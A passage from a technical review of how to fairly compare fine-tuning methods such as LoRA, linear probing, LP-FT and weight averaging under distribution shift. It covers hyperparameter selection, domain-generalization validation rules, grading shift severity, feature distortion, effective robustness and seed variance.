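$$x_{\text{new}} = x - \eta\lambda x = (1-\eta\lambda)\,x$$

The distance shrinks only if $\eta$ is below $2/\lambda$, so ten times the curvature requires about a tenth of the learning rate. Lee and colleagues measured the largest curvature at the start of training and found that PiSSA's was about ten times LoRA's. PiSSA's best learning rate was ten times lower. Two other variants had up to 100 times LoRA's curvature but best rates only 18 times lower, so the rule predicts the direction of the change in learning rate better than its size.

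Lee and colleagues picked each method's best setting by its test accuracy, with three runs per setting. This inflates every method's score and makes the ranking of close ones unreliable. Their broader conclusion, that none of these variants has a large and consistent advantage, is more secure. But the gaps between best scores reached about 2 points in some cases, enough to matter to some users and as large as the lead full fine-tuning had with untuned settings in the prompt-safety study. They also mention LoRA-One, a variant they didn't test, whose developers reported a gain of about 2% after thoroughly tuning the learning rate.

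### A tie that disappeared with new seeds

Ma (2026), in *LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity*, compared LoRA with "dense" training, which fully trains the same attention matrices that LoRA adapts. The rest of the network stays frozen apart from a new head, so this is not full fine-tuning. Ma trained a small image model, DeiT-Tiny, on 5,000 images, a fifth of them deliberately mislabelled. The score was the test loss (lower is better), which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label.

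Ma tuned each method's learning rate with three seeds per rate. At their best rates, LoRA with rank 128 and dense training tied, with losses of 1.945 and 1.948. Ma then trained both again at those rates with ten new seeds. The dense loss hardly changed, but LoRA's rose to 2.009. LoRA's loss was higher by 0.062 on average, with a 95% interval of 0.026 to 0.099, and it was higher on nine of the ten seeds.

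LoRA's selected learning rate was 0.002, and its results were much worse at 0.0028. Rates near such a breakdown are risky because runs can differ a great deal there, so three lucky runs can make one of these rates look like the best. In the prompt-safety search, for example, LoRA's seed SD on the validation data was 0.8 points at the best rate and 11.8 at the highest.

In Ma's comparison, LoRA's deficit was 0.118 when both methods used the same learning rate. Tuning the rate separately for each method roughly halved it.

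Changing the rank made a much larger difference. At rank 1, LoRA's loss was 1.571 without any tuning of the learning rate, far better than dense training at its best learning rate. Ma attributes this to the strong regularising effect of such a small update, which helps when many labels are wrong. LoRA therefore beats dense training on this dataset if the search includes the rank, but loses to it if the rank is fixed at 128. The experimenter has to decide before the search starts whether the claim is about LoRA with a tuned rank or LoRA at rank 128.

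### Selecting a model for an unfamiliar source

When the test data come from the same source as the training data, that source is the obvious place to get validation examples. Out-of-distribution tests have no equally good option. Validation examples from the training source may favour a configuration that isn't the best one for the test data. Using examples from the test source leaks information about the test, which undermines the usual claim that the method copes with data nobody had when building the model.

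Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, introduced a benchmark called DomainBed to study this problem. Each of its datasets covers several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. A model trains on all the domains but one, and the remaining domain is the test. They compared three selection rules:

| Rule | How it works | What it assumes |
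| --- | --- | --- |
| Training-domain validation | Hold back a fifth of each training domain, pool these examples, and pick the configuration with the highest accuracy on them | The test domain resembles the training domains |
| Leave-one-domain-out | Train several times, each time omitting a different training domain, and average the accuracies on the omitted domains. Retrain the winner on all of them | Training and test domains are draws from one larger population |
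| Oracle | Pick the configuration with the highest accuracy on validation examples from the test domain | Labelled examples from the test domain are available |

The oracle rule allowed one evaluation on the test domain per configuration, at the end of training, so researchers could not use it to decide when to stop training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz still did not consider the oracle rule a valid way to benchmark methods. They asked researchers to label such results clearly and never compare them with baselines tuned without an oracle.

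"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" compares nine training algorithms on seven datasets. One is plain training, which minimises the average error over all the training examples, and the other eight add something meant to help under distribution shift. Each algorithm gets 20 random hyperparameter configurations for every choice of test domain. The paper repeats the whole study three times, with new configurations, initial weights and data splits, for a total of 45,900 trained networks. Its standard errors therefore include variation from the random hyperparameter search, which error bars computed only over training seeds leave out.

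With training-domain validation, plain training averaged 67.0% over the seven datasets and the best algorithm averaged 67.2%. No algorithm beat plain training by more than a point on average under any of the three model-selection rules. Plain training also beat the previously published results of more elaborate methods on the four datasets where the researchers made that comparison. They suspect this was because they used a larger network, stronger data augmentation and careful tuning, as well as more training data on one dataset.

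The choice of selection rule could matter far more than this. In Colored MNIST, handwritten digits have colours that predict the label in two domains and mislead in the third. One of the algorithms, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every training domain. Its accuracy relative to plain training depended heavily on the rule:

| Selection rule | Plain training (%) | IRM (%) |
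| --- | --- | --- |
| Training-domain validation | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Oracle | 58.5 | 70.2 |

A model that relies on colour does well on validation examples where colour predicts the label, so selecting by training-domain validation tends to rule out the configurations in which IRM ignores colour. With the oracle, IRM leads by almost 12 points. That gap on one dataset is the main reason IRM's average over all seven rises from a point below plain training to slightly above it.

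### What has changed since DomainBed

DomainBed's results date from 2020 and mostly concern one pretrained image network, ResNet-50. They also compare training algorithms rather than fine-tuning methods, so they don't show whether LoRA or linear probing beats full fine-tuning. But comparing fine-tuning methods raises the same selection problem, and later work has made progress on parts of it.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued that a method for coping with shift is incomplete without its own selection rule. Li, Wu and colleagues (2022) proposed such a rule in *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*. They match each validation image with another that has a different label but similar incidental features, such as colour, so that colour no longer predicts the label in the enlarged validation set. They balance the training batches in the same way. They reached 71.2% accuracy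 on Colored MNIST, where the best possible is 75%, without any access to the test domain. A method can therefore beat plain training by a wide margin when the shift consists of a misleading correlation. This gain came from changing both training and selection, and it may not carry over to other kinds of shift.

Without assumptions about the test source, no selection rule that uses only training-source data can always pick the better checkpoint. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*. If two checkpoints classify some input differently, one possible test source contains only that input, with the first checkpoint's answer as the correct label, and another contains only the same input, with the second checkpoint's answer as the correct label. The rule has the same information in both cases, so it can't always pick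 the better checkpoint. Real shifts are less arbitrary than this, so a rule may still work well in practice.

In DomainBed, leave-one-domain-out validation generally did worse than training-domain validation, even though it imitates the move to a new domain. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tested a rule that combines the two. It takes the 16 best of 64 configurations by training-domain validation, then picks the one whose accuracy on omitted domains is high and consistent. Zaveri designed the rule on two image datasets and finalized it before testing it on two others with 14 test domains in total.

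The average gain over plain training-domain validation was 0.10 points, with a 95% interval of −0.69 to 0.96. All 14 chosen configurations scored better on the omitted training domains than the ones they replaced, but only five did better on the test domain. The interval is too wide to rule out a modest benefit, and Zaveri used one small network with short training runs.

Ordinary training-domain validation did fairly well in the same experiments. On the two development datasets, where Zaveri measured the test accuracy of all 64 configurations, the configuration it selected was on average 0.9 points below the best. The median configuration was 2.8 to 9.5 points below the best, depending on the test domain. Training-domain validation is a reasonable default for comparing adaptation methods, unless there is reason to suspect a misleading correlation like the one in Colored MNIST.

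Researchers still follow different rules for model selection. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) uses only training-domain validation and averages over three seeds. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising human activities from sensor data, relies mainly on training-domain validation and adds oracle results. *Moment Alignment* (2025) puts oracle results in its main text and training-domain results in an appendix, and it searches 5 configurations per algorithm where DomainBed recommends 20. It defends the oracle on the grounds that practitioners are unlikely to deploy a model without checking it on at least a little data from the new source. That is often true, but practitioners who have such data could also train on it, so a comparison meant for them should give every method that option.

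*Bayesian Cross-Modal Alignment Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) describes a compromise in which the validation data come from a third source that matches neither the training data nor the test data. Someone who trains on satellite images of North America and tests on images of Africa could choose the hyperparameters using images of South America. This avoids a direct leak, but it works only if methods that perform well under one shift also tend to perform well under the other.

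Pretraining may also leak information about the test data. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) reports that linear probing beat full fine-tuning when the network was pretrained on labelled images, but not when pretraining was self-supervised, which uses images without labels. The paper interprets this as a sign that labelled pretraining leaks information about the test data, and recommends self-supervised checkpoints or training from scratch. Another possible explanation is that labelled pretraining produces features that suit a linear classifier better. Either way, a linear probing result from one kind of checkpoint may not hold for the other.

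### Equal budgets and methods with many settings

Giving every method the same number of trials favours methods with few settings. Suppose a third of each setting's range gives good results and the settings don't interact. A random search over one setting needs 8 trials for a 95% chance of finding at least one good configuration. With three settings, only one configuration in 27 is good, so the search needs 80 trials. If both methods get 20 trials, the one with a single setting almost certainly finds a good configuration, while the one with three has about a 53% chance.

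Experimenters sometimes avoid the problem by leaving out complicated methods. Lee and colleagues included only changes to LoRA's architecture that add at most one setting, because more settings would have made the search much larger. So their conclusion doesn't cover the more complicated variants.

The same number of trials can also require different amounts of computation for different methods. A linear probing trial needs little compute, since the frozen network's features are computed only once. Weight averaging adds a setting, the mixing weight $\alpha$, but trying another value requires no further training. Computation also depends on the selection rule. Zaveri notes that with three training domains, leave-one-domain-out validation takes three training runs per configuration, while ordinary validation takes one.

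No single budget is fair for every purpose. Someone who can afford five trials should prefer a method that works after five, even if another would win after a hundred. According to Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, which of two models ranks higher can depend on how many configurations each is allowed to try. The best response is to report the score as a function of the budget, much as one can plot the expected best of $k$ seeds. If the validation scores of $B$ configurations in increasing order are $v_1, \dots, v_B$, then the expected best of $n$ configurations picked at random from them is

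$$\sum_{i=n}^{B} v_i\,\frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{B}{n}}$$

The fraction is the probability that $v_i$ is the highest of the $n$ scores. This calculation needs no extra training, because it reuses the results of the search. Applied to the six learning rates that Alderete and colleagues tried for each method, it gives:

| Learning rates tried | LoRA (%) | Full fine-tuning (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
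| 1 | 81.9 | 85.7 |
| 2 | 85.7 | 86.5 |
| 4 | 86.7 | 86.8 |
| 6 | 86.9 | 86.8 |

Full fine-tuning is clearly the safer choice for someone who will try only one rate from this range, but with four or more, the choice of method makes almost no difference. These are validation scores, so the final comparison still needs new seeds and test data. The curves depend on the range. Without the two highest rates, which were far too high for LoRA, LoRA's average for a single trial would be 85.8% and full fine-tuning's 86.5%. A paper that reports such curves should therefore state the range for each setting and how the researchers chose it.

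## Choosing test sets that run from mild to severe shift

Full fine-tuning often beats linear probing when the test data closely resemble the training data, but often loses when they don't. The winner on a single OOD test set therefore depends on how severe that test's shift is. Testing at several levels of severity can show where the better method changes, but the experimenter first needs a way to rank shifts by severity.

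### Grading severity

One option is to create the shift artificially and increase it in steps. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) does this with ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. The resulting benchmark, ImageNet-C, consists of ImageNet's validation images corrupted in 15 ways, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity.

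The same level can be much harder for one corruption than for another. Fog, for instance, hides an object more than a change in brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. If $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate on corruption $c$ at level $s$, the corruption error is

$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

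The average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error. ResNet-50, a later network, makes 57% as many errors as AlexNet under brightness changes and 89% as many under glass blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass. The formula makes corruptions comparable, but it adds up errors across the five severity levels, so the result doesn't show how a method does at each level.

The level numbers are also a poor guide to how much a distortion reduces current models' accuracy. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested models that answer questions about pictures, using 42 distortions at three levels. On one set of questions, glass blur at the lowest level reduced accuracy by 8.1 points on average, while darkening the picture at the highest level reduced it by only 1.6. For one family of models, glass blur did less harm as it got stronger, reducing accuracy by 7.0,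 5.6 and 4.1 points. Accuracy failed to fall steadily with severity in 30% of the combinations of model and distortion on this set, and in 56% on a second, harder set. Some of these failures are probably test-set noise, because the sets had only 869 and 532 questions and many distortions changed accuracy by less than a point.

*SwordBench* (2026) leaves out ImageNet-C's fifth and most severe level because the damage often hides the object. A low score at that level may mean only that the images have become impossible to classify.

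A bigger limitation is that performance on artificially corrupted images may be a poor guide to performance under natural shifts. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet networks on corrupted images and on ImageNetV2, a new test set collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. Doing better on corrupted images than ordinary accuracy would predict had a correlation of only 0.24 with doing better than predicted on ImageNetV2.

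A second option is to measure the distance between datasets. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness After Fine-Tuning* (Hwang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) introduced ImageNet-RIB, a benchmark built from eight variants of ImageNet, and measured how far apart the datasets were with an optimal-transport distance. This distance is the smallest total difference, counting both the examples and their classes, that can be achieved by matching one dataset's examples to another's.

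Which dataset was farthest from the others depended on how the images were represented. In pixels, it was the variant made of black-and-white sketches. In features computed by a pretrained network, it was ObjectNet, whose photographs show objects from unusual viewpoints and against unusual backgrounds. Feature distances matched the designers' intentions better, but they depend on which network computes the features. The distance from ImageNet to the fine-tuning data helped predict how much ImageNet accuracy would remain after full fine-tuning (correlations of −0.64 to −0.77 for four checkpoints), but it did not consistently predict OOD accuracy after fine-tuning. A distance between datasets ignores which features a model relies on, so a large visual change may not hurt accuracy, while a small one may hurt it badly.

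The third option is to use a reference model's accuracy drop, which measures difficulty directly, but the resulting scale depends on the model. ImageNet-A, for example, contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that networks less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet did little better than guessing on ImageNet-A. For networks more accurate than ResNet-50, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight extra points on ImageNet-A. The images were therefore especially hard for ResNet-50 and weaker networks, but much less so for better ones.

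Using one of the competing methods as the reference for severity is even worse, because the methods can rank the test sets differently. Kumar and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and tested on CIFAR-10.1, which was made in nearly the same way, and STL, which comes from a different source. Full fine-tuning lost 5.0 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 and 14.9 on STL, which makes STL look like the more severe shift. Linear probing lost 9.1 and 6.7, which gives the opposite order.

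No single measure is reliable enough on its own, so it makes sense to rank the test sets by how much performance drops for a few reference models outside the comparison, and to check that order against how the datasets were made. The experimenter should fix the order before seeing any results and plot artificial and natural shifts separately. The ID and OOD tests should also cover the same categories. ImageNet-A has only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so Taori and colleagues compare it with the ImageNet test images from those 200.

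### How fine-tuning can distort features

Kumar and colleagues explain linear probing's advantage under severe shift with a mechanism they call feature distortion. They illustrate it with inputs that have just two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Here is a version with invented values. The correct answer is

$$y = 2x_1 + 2x_2$$

Pretraining has produced the feature $x_1 + x_2$, and the head multiplies this feature by a single number $v$. The ideal head is therefore $v = 2$. In all the training examples, $x_2$ is 0.

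Linear probing keeps the feature fixed and learns $v = 2$, which fits the training data and gives the correct output for every input, including those where $x_2$ isn't 0.

Full fine-tuning can change the feature too, so write it as $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$, with both weights starting at 1. Let the new head start at $v = 0$. Training then proceeds as follows:

1. The model's answers are too small, so gradient descent increases both $v$ and $b_1$.
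2. The gradient for $b_2$ is proportional to $x_2$, which is 0 in every training example, so $b_2$ stays at 1.
3. Training stops when $v b_1 = 2$, because the model then fits the training data perfectly. With very small steps, $v^2 - b_1^2$ keeps its starting value of −1, so $v$ ends at about 1.25 and $b_1$ at about 1.60.

The fine-tuned model therefore computes $2x_1 + 1.25x_2$. Its error is $0.75x_2$, so it is right when $x_2 = 0$ and gets worse as the test data move further from the training data. For the input (1, 0.1), it gives 2.125 instead of 2.2, and for (1, 1), it gives 3.25 instead of 4.

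Fine-tuning changes both the head and the feature to fit the training data. The head stops at 1.25 because $b_1$ has also grown, but $b_2$ has not. If the head had started at 1, it would have ended at 1.41, so the random starting point changes the OOD error without changing any in-distribution prediction. LP-FT starts fine-tuning at $v = 2$, where the training error is already zero, so fine-tuning changes nothing.

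Stopping early doesn't help in this example, because the head rises from 0 to 1.25 and never gets near 2. Kumar and colleagues proved a general version for two-layer linear networks. As the pretrained features approach the ideal ones, linear probing's OOD loss becomes negligible compared with that of full fine-tuning at any point in its training. The proof assumes that the OOD inputs vary in directions that the training inputs don't cover. In distribution, full fine-tuning does better in theory, because if the features are slightly wrong, usually no head fits all the training data, whereas full fine-tuning can correct the features. The proof for LP-FT covers only perfect features, for which linear probing alone is already enough.

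### The 2022 experiments

Kumar and colleagues then compared the methods on real images, with six training datasets and ten OOD tests. They used a ResNet-50 for most datasets and CLIP for ImageNet, and chose learning rates and stopping points by in-distribution validation accuracy. These were the average accuracies:

| Method | ID accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
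| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| LP-FT | 85.7 | 68.9 |

The separate OOD tests vary much more than the averages suggest:

| Training data | OOD test | FT (%) | LP (%) | LP minus FT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 92.3 | 82.7 | −9.6 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 71.5 | 69.7 | −1.8 |
| Entity-30 (broad categories such as "fruit") | Other members of the same categories | 60.7 | 63.2 | 2.5 |
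| CIFAR-10 | STL | 82.4 | 85.1 | 2.7 |
| Living-17 (animals) | Other kinds of the same animals | 77.8 | 82.2 | 4.4 |
| Satellite images, North America | Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 | 4.6 |
| ImageNet | Sketches | 40.5 | 46.4 | 5.9 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-A | 27.8 | 45.7 | 17.9 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) | 52.4 | 70.6 | 18.2 |
| DomainNet sketches | Photographs, clip art and paintings | 55.5 | 79.7 | 24.2 |

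Full fine-tuning won only on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, the two mildest shifts by design, since both were built to reproduce the original datasets. Linear probing leads by 6.9 points on average, mostly because of the last three rows. Across the other seven tests, its average lead is only 1.2 points.

The evidence is also weaker than ten tests might suggest. Each setting had three runs, except the four ImageNet tests, which had one run per method. On the satellite images, the 90% interval for full fine-tuning was 32.0 ± 3.5, so its upper end was only about a point below linear probing's 36.6. Kumar and colleagues report that LP-FT was best on all ten OOD tests, but in their table, LP-FT scored 62.3% on Entity-30 and linear probing scored 63.2%, with overlapping intervals.

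To test the proposed mechanism, they chose stopping points and learning rates by OOD accuracy as a diagnostic. Full fine-tuning still averaged only 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probing. With a weaker pretrained checkpoint, full fine-tuning beat linear probing on Living-17's OOD test, 71% to 66%, as the theory predicts when pretrained features are poor.

They also measured how far fine-tuning moved each image's features. On Living-17, the features moved 0.0188 on average for ID images and 0.0167 for OOD images. The difference has the predicted sign but is small. The OOD features moved almost 90% as far as the ID features, whereas in the two-number example the feature weight for the unseen direction doesn't change. The stronger evidence is that LP-FT moved both sets of features less than a tenth as far and also did better on the OOD test.

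### Replications and challenges from 2025 and 2026

Feature distortion has become a standard explanation. *FRAMES-VQA* (2025), a benchmark for answering questions about images under shift, uses it to explain the purpose of linear probing and LP-FT. Two studies support the methods in other settings. *FACT* (2026) concludes that linear probing is usually better than full fine-tuning in active fine-tuning, where an algorithm chooses which examples to train on. *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) studies organisations that train a shared model without pooling their data and then fine-tune their own copies. It finds that LP-FT is better than the alternatives at adapting each copy while keeping the shared model's general knowledge.

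Other results are less favourable to LP-FT. *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) reports that it's generally ineffective for large image models when training data are scarce. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) argues that LP-FT only delays distortion. If the task needs new features, even a linear probe trained on unlimited data doesn't give the old features their ideal output weights, so the features become distorted as the head readjusts in the second stage. In the paper's experiments, the distortion was comparable to that of full fine-tuning and reduced test performance. This is compatible with the 2022 proof, which assumed perfect features, but it makes the proof a less useful guide to real tasks. The paper instead proposes giving the inner layers a smaller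 learning rate than the outer ones throughout training.

Linear probing can also fail badly under shift. *LARGO* reports that it scored 16 points below LoRA on the OOD tests, perhaps because the frozen features didn't suit the task.

The checkpoint may matter more than any of this. Hwang and colleagues, in experiments updated in 2025, fine-tuned models on one ImageNet variant at a time and tested them on the other seven. They then averaged the change in accuracy relative to the model before fine-tuning. These are results for one network design, ViT-B/16, pretrained on three datasets:

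| Method | ImageNet, 1,000 categories | ImageNet, about 21,000 categories | LAION-2B (two billion web images) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.3 | −5.5 | −38.1 |
| Linear probing | 0.7 | −0.3 | −2.0 |
| LP-FT | 2.3 | −2.6 | −37.1 |
| LoRA | 0.9 | −2.1 | −3.6 |
| Weight averaging (WiSE-FT) | 3.6 | 1.7 | −21.6 |

Linear probing ranks last in the first column and first in the third. LP-FT does better than full fine-tuning everywhere, but with the LAION-2B checkpoint it prevents almost none of the accuracy loss. A randomly initialized head can't have caused that loss, because every model in the table started with a trained ImageNet head. The size of the fine-tuning dataset seems to matter, since similar models lost less accuracy when fine-tuned on more images.

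LoRA's result was especially sensitive to the experimental setup. In a second set of experiments, Hwang and colleagues started directly from the LAION-2B version of CLIP, skipping the intermediate training on ImageNet and using a head made from the category names. LoRA lost 52.5 points, compared with 37.4 for full fine-tuning. Nearly all the methods in the main experiments used the same learning rate, so we don't know how they would rank if each were tuned. However, full fine-tuning still collapses at much smaller learning rates.

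The later work as a whole supports the 2022 claim that linear probing tends to perform better when the pretrained features already suit the task and the shift is large. There is less support for the more general claim that LP-FT combines the advantages of both methods.

### Where accuracy curves cross

Suppose two methods have these invented accuracies at five levels of severity:

| Level | Method A (%) | Method B (%) | A minus B |
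| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90 | 84 | 6 |
| 2 | 84 | 81 | 3 |
| 3 | 76 | 77 | −1 |
| 4 | 66 | 69 | −3 |
| 5 | 54 | 59 | −5 |
| Average | 74 | 74 | 0 |

A and B have the same average, but A is clearly better under mild shift and B under severe shift. Dropping level 5 would put A ahead on average, and dropping level 1 would put B ahead. The choice of test sets can therefore change which method has the higher average.

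The ImageNet results of Kumar and colleagues have this pattern. Full fine-tuning was 2.0 points ahead in distribution and 1.8 ahead on ImageNetV2, but 5.9 behind on sketches. For a mixture of sketches and images like those in ImageNetV2, full fine-tuning would be better only if more than about 77% of the images were like ImageNetV2. A user who roughly knows the mixture can calculate this from separate scores but not from a published average.

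A comparison should therefore report accuracy at every level, along with the crossing point and its uncertainty. In the invented table, A's lead falls from 3 to −1 between levels 2 and 3, so a straight line between the two puts the crossing at 2.75. Its standard error is roughly

$$\text{SE}_{\text{crossing}} \approx \frac{\text{SE}_{\text{difference}}}{|\text{slope}|}$$

where the slope is the change in the difference per level. If the difference has a standard error of 1 point, the slope of 4 points per level gives a standard error of 0.25 levels. If the slope were only half a point per level, the standard error would be 2 levels, and the crossing could be almost anywhere on the scale.

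This approximation fails when the curves may not cross. It is safer to resample the runs with replacement many times, redraw both average curves each time, and record where they cross. Each run should keep its scores at all levels together, because the same trained model produced them. The report should also give the share of resamples with no crossing or more than one. Fractions of a level have little meaning on a scale like ImageNet-C's, where the steps aren't equal, so "between levels 2 and 3" is often as precise as the result can be. For a few natural test sets with no common scale, it's enough to list which method leads on each one and how certain that lead is.

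Results for the worst level should be reported separately, since failures there may matter most to a user. In tests by Saxena and colleagues, 133 image distortions lowered accuracy by an average of about 2.1 points for Molmo2-8B and 2.5 for Qwen3-VL-8B, but the single worst distortion lowered it by 33.9 and 30.2 points, respectively. The lowest of many noisy scores tends to be too low, for the same reason that the best of several runs tends to be too high. Averaging over runs before looking for the worst level, or choosing the level in advance, helps avoid this bias.

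### Effective robustness

A method can do better on shifted data simply because it's better at the task in general. To separate the two, Taori and colleagues define effective robustness as OOD accuracy minus the value predicted from ID accuracy:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{ood}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{id}}(f)\big)$$

The function $\beta$ comes from fitting a line to the accuracies of many ordinary models, after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%.

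In their example, one model scores 80% in distribution and 75% under shift, while another scores 90% and 76%. Suppose ordinary models with these in-distribution accuracies typically score 72% and 78% under shift (invented figures). The first model's effective robustness is then 3 points and the second's is −2. The first loses less accuracy than expected, but the second is more accurate on the shifted data.

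Someone choosing a model would usually want to know how much a technique changes OOD accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, relative robustness, which is the size of that change. It can differ greatly from effective robustness. Networks trained to resist deliberately misleading images had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test with slightly different video frames. Their relative robustness averaged −8.5 points for ResNet-50 models, so users would have been better off with the ordinary version.

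Adaptation methods can also rank differently by effective robustness than by OOD accuracy. In another version of their benchmark, Hwang and colleagues stopped training at the best validation score. With the checkpoint pretrained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories, weight averaging raised OOD accuracy by 4.5 points and LoRA raised it by 2.6. But LoRA had higher effective robustness, at −3.7 compared with −11.6 for weight averaging. A likely reason is that methods like LoRA often learn the new task less well than full fine-tuning, which lowers the OOD accuracy that $\beta$ predicts for them. Effective robustness helps explain why a method does well under shift, but it's a poor basis for choosing a method unless the raw ID and OOD accuracies are reported beside it.

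### Whether in-distribution accuracy predicts the rest

Effective robustness assumes that ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy fairly well. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found that it often does. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and plotted each one's accuracy on shifted data against its ID accuracy. With the axes stretched in a similar way, the points fell close to a straight line on many datasets. The line explained 99.7% of the variance for one remake of CIFAR-10 and 98.4% for satellite images from later years. Changing the hyperparameters, training time or amount of training data moved models along the line but rarely off it.

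One exception even then was Camelyon17, a set of microscope images in which a model has to find tumours in tissue from a hospital it hasn't seen. Models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracy anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95%, and the spread stayed large after averaging ten runs of each model. Gaussian noise added to CIFAR-10 images also broke the pattern. On photographs from wildlife cameras, pretrained models followed a different line from models trained from scratch.

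In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found that models with higher ID performance had lower OOD performance on several real datasets. In such cases, anyone who selects models by ID performance will miss the best ones for shifted data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) identified one possible cause in *Accuracy on the wrong line*. Wrong labels in the training data, combined with features irrelevant to the task, can be enough to make the correlation negative.

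The broadest study of fine-tuned models falls between these positions. Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, fine-tuned over 31,000 networks and examined 172 pairs of ID and OOD datasets. They found four patterns:

- OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy along a clear line.
- Models with nearly the same ID accuracy, usually close to 100%, differed widely in OOD accuracy.
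- OOD accuracy was very poor for every model, whatever its ID accuracy.
- There was no clear relationship.

They never saw OOD accuracy fall systematically as ID accuracy rose. Of all the measures they tried, ID error was the best predictor of OOD error, so they still recommend maximising ID accuracy. Scores on artificially corrupted images behaved much like ID scores and may add little information beyond them.

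The disagreement with Teney and colleagues may come partly from which models each group looked at. When models differ mainly in quality, ID and OOD accuracy tend to rise together. A trade-off between the two is easier to see among models of similar quality that rely on different features. Inverse correlations exist, but they seem to be uncommon across ordinary fine-tuned networks.

For comparing two adaptation methods, even a strong correlation settles less than it seems to. Suppose OOD accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points across a large collection of models, and ID accuracy explains 98.4% of the variance. The remaining variation has a standard deviation of

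$$10 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.984} \approx 1.3 \text{ points}$$

which is plenty to reverse the order of two methods that are a point apart. A whole family of methods can also lie off the line, as linear probing did in the 2022 experiments. High ID accuracy is a reasonable way to narrow a long list of candidates, but the final comparison needs OOD tests.

### Comparing adjustable methods as curves

Weight averaging has no single score, because each value of $\alpha$, from 0 (the pretrained network) to 1 (the fine-tuned one), gives a different pair of ID and OOD accuracies. Take these invented results:

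| $\alpha$ | ID accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 68 | 60 |
| 0.25 | 77 | 66 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 65 |
| 0.75 | 82 | 62 |
| 1 | 82.5 | 57 |

Suppose a new method scores 76% in distribution and 65.5% out of distribution. A paper that compares it only with weight averaging at $\alpha = 0.5$ can report a half-point gain under shift. But weight averaging at $\alpha = 0.25$ beats the new method on both measures, so the apparent gain comes from choosing a different balance between ID and OOD accuracy.

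Comparisons at one value of $\alpha$ are common, partly because Wortsman and colleagues suggested 0.5 as a default. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) uses 0.5 by default, though it also compares several values on Camelyon17. The ImageNet-RIB results show that a comparison at one value can be uninformative. With the LAION-2B checkpoint, weight averaging lost 21.6 points of OOD accuracy. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 would have avoided the loss by restoring the original model, but that model has learned nothing from the new data. Only a plot of both accuracies across values of $\alpha$ can show whether some value in between is a good compromise.

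*Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) takes the better approach and plots one point for each $\alpha$. It also averages its own fine-tuned model with the pretrained one, which gives the new method a curve as well. This makes the comparison fairer, because weight averaging can follow almost any method that fine-tunes the original weights. If the new method's curve lies above the old one at every ID accuracy a user might accept, the new method is better for that user. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how much ID accuracy the user will give up.

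All the points on a curve come from the same fine-tuning run and share its random variation, so the uncertainty should be shown by drawing one curve per run. Anyone deploying a single model should choose $\alpha$ on validation data, like any other hyperparameter.

Other methods have similar controls. A penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights can be stronger or weaker, and fine-tuning can stop earlier or later. Sweeping one method's control over its full range while leaving a competitor's at its default gives the first method an advantage unrelated to how well it adapts the network.

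## How much accuracy moves between seeds, in and out of distribution

Suppose two runs of one method, identical except for the seed, score 83% and 84% on the same test set. The second network may be better, in which case it would probably also do better on new data from the same source. Or the two may be equally good, and the second happened to get more of these particular examples right, which is called test-set noise. The standard deviation across seeds (seed SD) includes both real differences between networks and test-set noise, and the real differences are often much larger under distribution shift.

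### Lucky seeds on half a test set

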